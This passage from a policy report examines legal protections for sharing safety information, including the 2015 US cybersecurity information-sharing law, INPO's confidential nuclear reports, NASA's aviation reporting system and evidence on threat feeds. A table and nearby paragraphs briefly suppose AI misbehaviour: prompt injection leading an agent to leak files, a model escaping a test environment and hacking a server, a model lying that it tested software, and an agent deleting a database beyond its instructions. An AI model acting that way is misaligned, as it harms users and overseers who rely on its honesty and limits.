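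The Act creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning. According to another section of the U.S. Code, it also doesn't let federal agencies demand information or supply indicators only to companies that provide some in return. The government therefore cannot use the Act to limit sharing to contributors, which is how free riding is removed in the five-firm example. Private bodies can still set that condition for their own members.

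### Antitrust

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but usually judge exchanges of information by their effects. A meeting about security failures is unlikely to harm customers, but people who know one another's businesses well may drift into discussing prices, customers or future products.

Under the 2015 Act, private companies do not break antitrust law when, for a cybersecurity purpose, they exchange indicators or defensive measures or help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. The exemption does not permit them to fix prices, divide up a market, organize boycotts, or exchange price information or customer lists (U.S. Code, 2019).

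The exemption covers exchanging information and giving help, so five banks could tell one another that a supplier's software has a dangerous flaw and help one another repair the damage. If they also agreed to stop buying from the supplier, they might be organising a boycott. An agreement among AI developers to delay their next models until they had all fixed a shared weakness would be similarly risky, because it would restrict what the companies sell rather than share information or give help.

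The antitrust authorities were relaxed about companies sharing security information well before the Act. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. They reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from information about prices or output.

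This suggests that the exemption changed the actual risk less than it changed the advice lawyers could give. Official guidance does not bind a private company that brings its own antitrust case, and agencies can withdraw it, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in December 2024 with their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A law protects companies more reliably, but only for the kinds of information it covers. To discuss failures outside its scope, companies have to rely on ordinary precautions, such as a written agenda, a lawyer in the room and a ban on commercial topics.

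### Regulators

Federal, state and local governments may not use the indicators a company provides under the Act to regulate its lawful activities or to take enforcement action over them. Regulators may, however, use the information to help write new cybersecurity rules. A bank's report could therefore contribute to a stricter rule for all banks, but it should not lead to a fine for the bank that sent it.

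The word "lawful" makes this protection weaker than full immunity, because a company is less protected if its report reveals that it broke the law. Federal agencies may also use indicators to investigate or prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets, and to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm.

The Act also leaves all other reporting duties in place. If a bank shares information about an attack through FS-ISAC and must also report the attack to its regulator, the regulator can act on the required report as usual. A 2022 law will add a much broader duty for companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its detailed rule, which was still under White House review in late November 2026.

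Some sharing bodies add their own barriers, such as the separation between E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff, but these come from internal rules, not the Act.

### Publicity

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Indicators shared under the 2015 Act are exempt, and officials cannot choose to release them. State and local open-records laws do not apply to them either.

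The exemption stops governments from publishing the information, but it may get out in other ways. An employee may talk to a reporter, or customers may obtain internal documents during a lawsuit. The bank may also have to announce the incident itself. Since late 2023, most companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The exemption is therefore most valuable for failed attacks and other near misses, which companies seldom have to announce.

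### Would a report about an AI model qualify?

Congress passed the Act seven years before ChatGPT appeared. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an "action" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. An action can meet this definition without a human attacker, but it must threaten a system or its data, and many of the failures that worry AI developers threaten people instead.

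| Event an AI developer might report | Would the Act probably cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on a web page make an AI agent send private files to a criminal | Yes | The report describes an attack on data and a way past its protections |
| A model escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's server | Yes, for the technical details | The model's action threatens a computer system, whoever or whatever took it |
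| A rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, known as a distillation attack | Unclear | The rival may have broken only the terms of use, and the Act excludes mere breaches of consumer terms |
| A user persuades a model to explain how to make a poison | No | The safeguard protects people, while a "security control" under the Act protects computer systems and data |
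| A model falsely tells a user that it has tested some software | No | Nobody has tried to attack a system |

Cases in between would depend on the meaning of "unauthorised". Suppose a customer gives an AI agent permission to tidy a database and the agent deletes it. The agent has harmed the system's availability, but it used access the customer gave it. The developer could argue that the deletion went beyond the customer's instructions, though a court might see an ordinary malfunction.

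Even a report that qualifies would get only partial protection. A developer could describe how its model escaped and which software flaw it used. It would be riskier to explain that a particular training method had taught the model to ignore restrictions, which might be the most useful lesson for competitors. The developer could argue that the training flaw is a security weakness, since the definition includes any feature of software that helps defeat a security control. That argument seems reasonable for an escape, but it does not help a developer reporting that its model lied.

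In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, says there is a good argument that the existing text could cover a lot of what AI companies need. He would still like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks. Experts consulted by the GAO were more worried, and said uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options.

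MeriTalk (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would add a definition of AI to the Act and deal with AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The bill would help companies that defend their networks with AI, but it would not obviously protect a developer that reports its own model's deception.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. Since those ten years ended, it has renewed the Act only for short periods, each time in a government funding law.

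| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short renewal |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second renewal |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

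The February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 therefore regained its protection four months later, but its lawyers could not have known this would happen when they were deciding whether to share.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal of the Act. He wants to add a provision forbidding federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He accuses the agency CISA of trying to influence what people could post about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, but the Act, which shares the agency's initials, deals with a different subject. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the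 Trump administration's own cyber officials have asked for a straightforward extension.

The annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July 2026 would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate's version has no such provision, and a Senate vote on 14 July to begin debating it failed by 50 votes to 46, for unrelated reasons. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged the negotiators to keep the House's extension.

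By 23 November Congress had not agreed on a renewal. As the 11 December deadline approached, lawmakers had not settled spending totals, and the White House had sent Congress a list of requests for another stopgap bill, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Another short extension may be the easiest option, since the last three renewals came in funding laws. A longer one should become more likely in January, when Senator Maggie Hassan is due to take over Paul's committee. She has co-sponsored a bill to renew the Act for ten years without changes.

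### Did companies share less during the lapses?

The little evidence available suggests that letting the law lapse has had a small effect on sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the first lapse seemed to have had limited impact. In October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Before the first lapse, many people had expected a serious drop in sharing. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned that companies might hold back information without protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims, regulators and public-records requests.

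Daniel is well placed to notice a large drop, and he has no obvious reason to play down the damage because he wants the Act renewed. But his members had already committed to sharing and had contracts and working relationships in place. His experience would not include a hospital that was considering joining an ISAC in October 2025 and decided to wait. Neither source gives counts of indicators before, during and after a lapse.

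The lapses were also short. A company might keep sharing information for six weeks because it expected Congress to restore the law, but stop if the protection ended permanently. Daniel said CISA was issuing fewer alerts at the time because it had less money and staff, so a fall in federal warnings would not show that companies had stopped sharing.

The uncertainty does threaten at least one new programme, the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, in which companies and agencies work together to find and fix software weaknesses quickly. In July, industry associations told House leaders that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The associations were lobbying for an extension, but their point about new programmes fits Daniel's. Lawyers are likely to be more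 cautious about joining a new scheme than about continuing an old one.

### Closed meetings with the government

Companies sometimes need to discuss a threat with officials before anyone can list its indicators. Such meetings can fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and make their records available. Few companies would describe an unrepaired weakness under those conditions.

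In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) to avoid this problem. The department used its power to exempt its advisory committees from the 1972 law, so companies and officials could meet and plan in private. In March 2025 the department closed CIPAC. Companies could still talk among themselves in their ISACs and share indicators under the 2015 Act, but they had lost the main protected setting for discussions with the government.

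The department's 2026 replacement, ANCHOR-CI, can help with the rules on open meetings, but only Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law or from lawsuits. A power company that describes a new kind of attack to officials and competitors at a closed meeting still needs the 2015 Act to protect it from those risks, and the Act covers only indicators, defensive measures and help in dealing with a threat. Even if the meeting is privately run, officials' notes and emails remain federal records, which anyone can obtain under FOIA unless an exemption applies.

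### How INPO's reports stayed secret

INPO has no equivalent of the 2015 Act. Its reports on plant events have stayed confidential largely because of an eight-year court case. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for a set of these reports. INPO had given them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not share them without INPO's consent.

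The NRC refused to release INPO's reports, relying on a FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a test from 1974, information was confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The second part was little use to INPO because American nuclear utilities barely competed with one another. The two sides therefore argued for years about whether publication would make INPO's reports less frank and less useful to the NRC.

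In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington adopted a simpler test for information that people give the government voluntarily. Such information is confidential if the supplier would not normally release it to the public. INPO gave its reports only to its members and a few others on restricted terms, so it won. The court kept the 1974 test for information that the government requires people to provide.

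Public Citizen's lawyers pointed out that the NRC could have ordered the plants to hand over the reports, in which case the stricter test would have applied. They feared that agencies and companies would arrange "voluntary" submissions to keep information from the public. The majority replied that FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, objected on behalf of the four dissenters that the new test did not let judges independently check whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

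The Supreme Court changed the law again in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amounts that individual shops received from the food stamp programme. The court abandoned the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

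INPO's reports would very probably pass this test, since INPO keeps them private and the NRC accepted them on that basis. The test changes more for information that companies must provide by law, which agencies can now withhold more easily. But under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency can withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about what kind of harm this means for business information.

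### Does the secrecy do more good than harm?

INPO argues that people speak more openly when they know their words will stay within the industry. A shift supervisor who expects their interview to appear in a newspaper or be read out in court will be careful to admit nothing. The resulting report might name a failed part without mentioning that the crew had ignored warnings about it for months. Other plants would then learn much less, and the reports Public Citizen gained access to would be less useful.

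This account of how people behave is sensible but difficult to test, because nobody can compare INPO's reports with the ones its members would have written for the public. The Peach Bottom case gives reason to doubt it, because Philadelphia Electric knew that INPO kept its findings private, and its managers were still not fully truthful with INPO about sleeping operators. Confidentiality can make honest people more open, but it does much less to make a defensive management co-operate.

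Secrecy also had a drawback there. INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5, more than a year before the NRC shut it down, but people living near the plant, the company's shareholders and Pennsylvania's officials did not know. Had they known, they might have pressed the company to act sooner. But publishing grades might also have led INPO to soften later ones, because a published 5 could cost a company far more than a private one, and its chief executive would fight it much harder.

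Interview notes and early guesses about causes need the most protection, since publishing them could embarrass individuals and mislead readers. Finished lessons that plants have already acted on need less, as do overall figures on how often members carry out INPO's recommendations. The governments' nuclear reporting system already publishes summaries while keeping the full reports confidential. INPO could do the same, though removing a plant's name may not conceal its identity, because so few American companies run reactors and the NRC publishes its own event reports.

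### Aviation's alternative

Aviation uses a different form of protection, sending reports to an organisation that has no power to punish the people who file them. The space agency NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for most of the system.

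The system followed a crash that, like the Three Mile Island accident, came after a similar incident whose lessons had not reached the people who needed them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

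In spring 1975 the FAA started a programme to collect reports of such near misses and promised not to punish most of those who sent them. Many pilots and controllers did not trust it. The FAA wrote the rules, investigated violations, could suspend a pilot's licence and employed the controllers. Anyone who admitted a mistake had to trust one part of the agency to keep the report from another, and trust the agency not to withdraw its promise later. The FAA recognised the problem within months and asked NASA to receive and process the reports instead. The new system opened in April 1976.

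Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends to 6,000 feet instead of 8,000, but nobody is hurt. The pilot sends NASA a form describing what happened and why. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read it and may call the pilot for more details. They stamp the date on the part of the form with the pilot's name, return that part to the pilot, and keep no copy. They remove details that could identify the pilot or the airline before adding the report to a database that anyone can search.

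If the report reveals a continuing danger, such as two nearby navigation points with similar-sounding names, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but cannot order them to act. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, with extracts from reports, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another without knowing who made it.

The stamped slip is the pilot's protection. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report to ASRS as evidence for a penalty, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn about the wrong altitude from radar and conclude that the pilot broke a rule. In that case it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the following conditions hold:

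- The violation was accidental, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The finding itself stays on the pilot's record. Reports about accidents and crimes are not confidential, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

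These limits answer the main objection to protecting people who report, which is that careless pilots could escape punishment by filling in a form. The protection gives pilots who make an honest mistake a good reason to report it quickly, while the FAA can still punish deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976 and says it has never revealed the identity of someone who reported in confidence.

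The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, however. People choose what to send, and a pilot who thinks the FAA has noticed a mistake has an extra reason to file. If reports of wrong altitudes double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or more of them may have heard about the protection. NASA does not investigate each report, and it warns users of the database against treating it as a representative sample.

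ASRS protects individuals, whereas the 2015 Act and INPO's secrecy mainly protect companies. An airline mechanic can tell NASA about a dangerous shortcut without asking the airline's lawyers, and the airline cannot stop the report. NASA can also remove the mechanic's name, leaving many thousands of others who could have written the report. In an industry with only a few companies, an independent body could remove an employee's name too, but insiders might recognise the company from a single technical detail.

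## Does sharing cyber threat information prevent attacks?

A warning prevents an attack only if a company shares it, others receive it while it is still useful and act on it, and their action stops something that would have done harm. Researchers and auditors have measured the first two steps in some detail. They know less about what recipients do with warnings, and even less about whether sharing reduces losses.

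### Is the information shared?

The most detailed public figures concern Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), CISA's free feed. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reviews AIS every two years. These totals come from the inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) and include defensive measures as well as indicators.

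| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

In a September 2024 audit, the inspector general examined the fall in indicators after 2020. The main cause was that an unnamed federal agency stopped contributing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system to AIS. The part of AIS reserved for federal agencies shrank from about 9.5 million indicators in 2021 to 0.4 million in 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. That accounts for almost all of the fall in total indicators between those years.

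The loss of participants is harder to explain. The inspector general blamed it partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without giving a reason, but that cannot be the main cause, because the number of participants had already halved in 2021. CISA also never launched a planned online marketplace that would have advertised the service, and one major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research. The inspector general repeatedly tried and failed to interview CISA's senior executives about these decisions.

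CISA agreed to recruit more participants and to keep proper records of what AIS cost, which it had been unable to tell the auditors. It promised to evaluate the service and possible alternatives by July 2025. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* noted that CISA's reply did not mention performance metrics, so the inspector general left that issue unresolved. A year later CISA was still working on its recruitment strategy. It said AIS cost about $1 million a month to run and that it had no near-term plans to close the service.

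Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, not far above the year before. The yearly total also apparently counts many indicators twice, because it adds the collections together.

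These figures describe one government programme and probably understate how many organisations it reaches, because participating ISACs can pass indicators on to their members. Companies that left may also have moved to other channels. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies under the 2015 Act, which has since lapsed twice, had helped sharing between federal bodies and others. But in November 2026, GAO reported that several experts still saw insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI.

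### Is it new, and does it arrive in time?

Even a feed with millions of indicators can be of little use if they are old, wrong or already known. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, evaluates 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files' fingerprints, collected between December 2017 and July 2018. The sources included public lists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies shared data.

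The feeds had little in common. Of the addresses that scan the internet for vulnerable computers, 73 percent appeared in only one feed. So did 88 percent of the addresses that try to guess passwords and over 97 percent of those linked to other threats, such as spam. A company that relied on one feed would therefore have missed most of what the others contained.

Li and colleagues also wanted to know how much all the feeds together had missed. For scanning, they could check against a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that contacts many of them within minutes is probably scanning. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. The feeds listed about 425,000, of which about 364,000 also appeared in the telescope's records. This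 gives two very different results:

**Share of listed addresses that the telescope also saw = 364,000 ÷ 425,000 ≈ 86 percent**

**Share of the telescope's scanners that the feeds listed = 364,000 ÷ 20,700,000 ≈ 1.8 percent**

The feeds were mostly accurate about the addresses they listed, but they missed nearly all the others. They included a larger share of the busiest scanners, but still only about a tenth of those that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

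Scanning is easy to measure, but it isn't the threat that worries banks most. Much of it is indiscriminate, and a bank is barely harmed if its feed omits a scanner looking for a weakness the bank fixed years ago. The telescope cannot measure how well feeds cover a criminal group that writes convincing emails to bank employees. The low coverage is therefore a reason not to rely on feeds of scanning addresses, but it is a poor estimate of how many serious attacks feeds miss.

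Delay and errors matter more directly. Most of the scanning feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first saw it, and the slowest took almost nine days. An attacker who changes addresses daily would usually have switched to a new one by then. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox, so a company that blocked everything on the list could have cut its own staff off from those services. Li and colleagues found similar overlap and delay in data from 2016.

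*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading commercial suppliers and found little overlap. Subscriptions in this market cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Researchers seldom see this material because customers are not allowed to share it, but one member of the team was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both feeds. The two suppliers claimed to follow many of the same groups of attackers. For 22 of these groups, only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the indicators, depending on the type, appeared in both feeds. When both suppliers listed an indicator, the later one was about a month behind on average.

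Suppliers give the same group different names, so Bouwman and colleagues matched the names using a list kept by a security researcher. Mistakes in that list could have hidden some overlap. However, the team treated an indicator as valid for 360 days, which gave the two feeds a generous chance to match, and found almost no overlap when it compared the feeds as a whole.

Little overlap between the addresses in different feeds is a good reason to share them, since companies that see different attacks can learn from one another. But it also means that a company can combine several feeds and still have large gaps in its coverage.

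Sharing seems to add most when a threat is new. During the COVID-19 pandemic, volunteers formed a large community, the CTC, to pool information about online threats. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands*, checked whether existing systems for detecting abuse already knew the web domains on the CTC's blocklist when the community added them. The systems knew 58.4 percent of all the domains, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19. Some of the domains they didn't know may have been harmless sites listed by mistake, so these figures may overstate how many new threats the volunteers found.

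Government warnings have sometimes been late or incomplete. In 2023 GAO reported that the FBI had briefed one organisation outside the federal government about a threat about five months after it was first identified. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reported that an earlier inspector general audit found AIS did not always give participants the information they needed to deal with a threat. The 2025 review found all 34 unclassified items in its sample timely and adequate, but that is a very small sample of the more than 11 million CISA shared over the two years in question.

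### Do recipients act on it?

An indicator helps only if someone uses it to block an address, search old records or repair a weakness. CISA officials told the inspector general that participants had more trouble finding indicators relevant to their sector than handling the volume. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so a hospital using one has to choose which to load. If the indicators aren't labelled by sector, the hospital may ignore them all and use a smaller set made for hospitals.

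Incompatible software also makes the feed less useful. Many security products do not fully support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, the standards that AIS uses, so staff cannot easily move indicators from the feed into the tools that block attacks. Few federal agencies have bought the specialised platforms that would help. CISA's scores can help recipients filter out doubtful indicators, but a hospital cannot tell from them whether the attackers are interested in hospitals.

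Only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached replied, all of them private organisations. They said AIS was useful and protected their systems effectively. Regular users of a service are more likely to answer questions about it, so these replies are weak evidence about the other 125.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat information, 11 in the Netherlands and 3 in Japan. These users worried much less about gaps in coverage than researchers had assumed. They were short of analysts' time, so they preferred small, carefully chosen sets of indicators to large ones with many false alarms. They judged suppliers mostly by informal impressions. Besides blocking attacks, they used the information to brief managers, train staff and look for intruders.

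This makes sense for a busy team, but it means a supplier can miss many attacks and still satisfy its customers. Analysts notice every false alarm because each one takes time to investigate, but they may never learn of an attack missing from the feed. The interviews were too few to show how common these views are, but they suggest that an ISAC would help its members more by selecting and explaining warnings than by sending more of them.

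AI could ease the shortage of time. GAO notes that defenders can use generative AI to analyze large amounts of network information quickly. It also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well such systems attack or defend. A security team could use AI to sort thousands of indicators in minutes without knowing how many important ones the AI had discarded.

### Are there fewer or smaller losses?

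Whether sharing prevents attacks is the hardest part to measure. Li and colleagues compared feeds with one another and with outside records of threats, and Bouwman and colleagues compared suppliers and talked to customers. Neither team measured whether subscribers suffered fewer breaches. More recently, Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about 6 million records in the STIX format for *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They describe research on how well shared data reduces attacks as limited.

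A lower breach rate among ISAC members than non-members would not by itself show that membership prevents attacks. Suppose that 5 percent of members and 10 percent of non-members suffer a serious breach in a year. Membership may have halved the risk, but companies with a good security team are more likely to join an ISAC, and they would probably have had fewer breaches anyway. The comparison could also understate the benefit of membership, if companies join because criminals already attack them often. Comparing only companies of similar size would not be enough, since two hospitals with the same number of beds can differ greatly in how quickly they patch their software.

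Prevented attacks also leave little evidence. When a bank's filter blocks a fake payroll page, its records show that an employee clicked on a link, but not whether the employee would have entered a password, whether the bank's other defences would have stopped the criminals, or how much money they would have taken. Counting blocked connections as prevented attacks would greatly exaggerate the benefit. But a bank that reads about a new trick and changes how its help desk resets passwords may prevent a serious theft without recording anything.

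Attackers can respond to sharing by replacing a blocked address or by moving on to companies that did not get the warning, which shifts the harm from members to others. Suppliers of threat information argue that sharing also makes attacks more work, because a group that is caught once has to rebuild everything it uses. The month-long delay that Bouwman and colleagues measured casts some doubt on this, because attackers can keep using an address against one supplier's customers for a month after the other supplier's customers can recognise it.

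AI is making it easier for attackers to adapt. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to find new techniques in security research and test malicious code against different security products. A list of old file fingerprints will only briefly hinder an attacker who can produce and test new versions this easily. Even a description of the attacker's methods may soon be outdated, because the agents were also looking for new ones.

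Raw counts of attacks do not show whether sharing information prevents them. In the American food and agriculture sector, reported ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose from 167 in 2023 to 295 in 2025, with another 227 in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from the sector's ISAC cited in MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness*. The increase does not mean that the ISAC failed, because criminals may have attacked the sector more often, or the ISAC may have become better at learning of attacks. Without the ISAC, the number of attacks might have been higher.

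CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a few infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024. According to DHS OIG, it had decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had no firm count of successes.

Individual cases can show how sharing helps, but not how often. According to Denise Anderson, belonging to FS-ISAC helped the small Midwestern bank that attackers hit by mistake in 2012. But the bank got help from other members' staff after the attack had succeeded, rather than a warning beforehand, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to recover on its own.

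MS-ISAC's recent loss of members makes a better study possible, because a town's membership now depends partly on whether its state pays for it, and less on how seriously the town takes security. Researchers could compare how breaches changed after 2025 in states that pay and in states that do not. States that pay may also spend more on other security measures, which would still distort the result somewhat. The breach figures would have to come from insurers or another outside source, because towns that have left MS-ISAC have little reason to keep reporting breaches to it.

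## Do the nuclear operators' associations make plants safer?

American nuclear plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns and serious faults than they did in the early 1980s, and their workers receive much less radiation. INPO probably deserves some credit, but many other things changed over the same period, and these measures are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Davis-Besse came close to a major accident in 2002 and Fukushima Daiichi had one in 2011, and in both cases the operator had received warnings.

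### Forty years of improvement

The evidence comes mainly from the industry and its regulator, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, makes its case in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), which includes the fall in scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns. Its earlier *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) gives workers' radiation doses for 1980, and the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* gives recent ones. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* covers significant events, such as degraded safety equipment or a shutdown with complications.

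| US measure | Early value | Later value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams, median per 7,000 hours of running | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2018) | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns, all plants | 285 (1988) | 48 (2019) | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| Significant events per reactor | Almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) | NRC |
| Workers' total dose per boiling-water reactor, in person-rem | 859 (1980) | 95 (2024) | Nuclear Energy Institute; NRC |
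| Workers' total dose per pressurized-water reactor, in person-rem | 417 (1980) | 32 (2024) | Nuclear Energy Institute; NRC |

A person-rem total is the combined dose of everyone who worked at the reactor. The association and the NRC calculate it slightly differently (184 and 205 for boiling-water reactors in 1997), but the difference is much too small to explain the fall.

Most of the drop in shutdowns came early. There were already about 80 in 1998, and there were 48 in 2019, or one per reactor every two years. Some of the industry's critics also see improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Near Misses at US Nuclear Power Plants in 2015* (2016) counted ten events in 2015 that may have raised the risk of a meltdown at least tenfold, roughly half as many as in 2010 or 2011.

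There is less public evidence that WANO makes plants safer. Peter Prozesky, then its chief executive, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that the industry's results had improved steadily since WANO's founding and that most met WANO's goals, but he gave no figures. The same magazine reported in 2000 that WANO's worldwide results for scrams and radiation doses were starting to level off. ISOE (2025), an international programme on radiation protection, says doses at the world's nuclear plants have fallen steadily since the early 1990s. It lists sharing experience as one cause, along with regulation, new technology, plant modifications and better water chemistry.

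### What else changed?

The NRC tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and required immediate notice of serious events. The NRC's *Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) lists these changes as reasons plants became safer and does not mention INPO. The Nuclear Energy Institute credits INPO, but also the NRC, the utilities' own safety culture and a greater focus on the equipment that matters most for safety.

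Some separate evidence suggests that regulation helped. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors had fewer reportable safety events if they had gone through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence. The result held after controlling for many other differences between reactors, though an unmeasured difference could still explain it.

Better training is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because it resulted partly from INPO's training standards. A study that controlled for training would therefore underestimate INPO's effect.

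The plants also got older. More than 40 American reactors entered service between 1980 and 1998, and new reactors tend to scram more often while their operators find and fix early faults. Some of the fall in scrams would probably have happened anyway as these reactors matured. Wear should eventually have the opposite effect, but the World Nuclear Association's *Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025) found no overall decline with age in the share of potential output that reactors produce. Closures could also have improved the averages by removing the worst plants, but the Nuclear Energy Institute found that this made very little difference to the NRC's indicators since 2000.

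Owners also had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is off. The median American reactor could supply 62.7 percent of its maximum output in 1980 and more than 90 percent by 2000. Refuelling now takes about a third as long as it did in 1990.

Shorter refuelling stops also cut radiation doses, because much of the work in radioactive areas happens while the reactor is shut down. At River Bend in Louisiana, the NRC recorded a collective dose of 293 person-rem in 2023, when the reactor was off for 148.5 days, and 27 in 2024, when it ran all year. A low dose can therefore mean good radiation protection or less work. A plant could lower its dose by putting off an awkward inspection.

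### What happened when plants changed owners

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities whose prices had been regulated sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. To separate the effect of ownership from other changes during this period, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors after the sales with how it changed over the same years at reactors that utilities kept.

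Suppose the sold reactors went from 1.0 unplanned shutdowns a year to 0.5, while the others went from 0.9 to 0.6. Shutdowns fell by 0.5 at the sold reactors and by 0.3 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new national regulation. It works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the sales.

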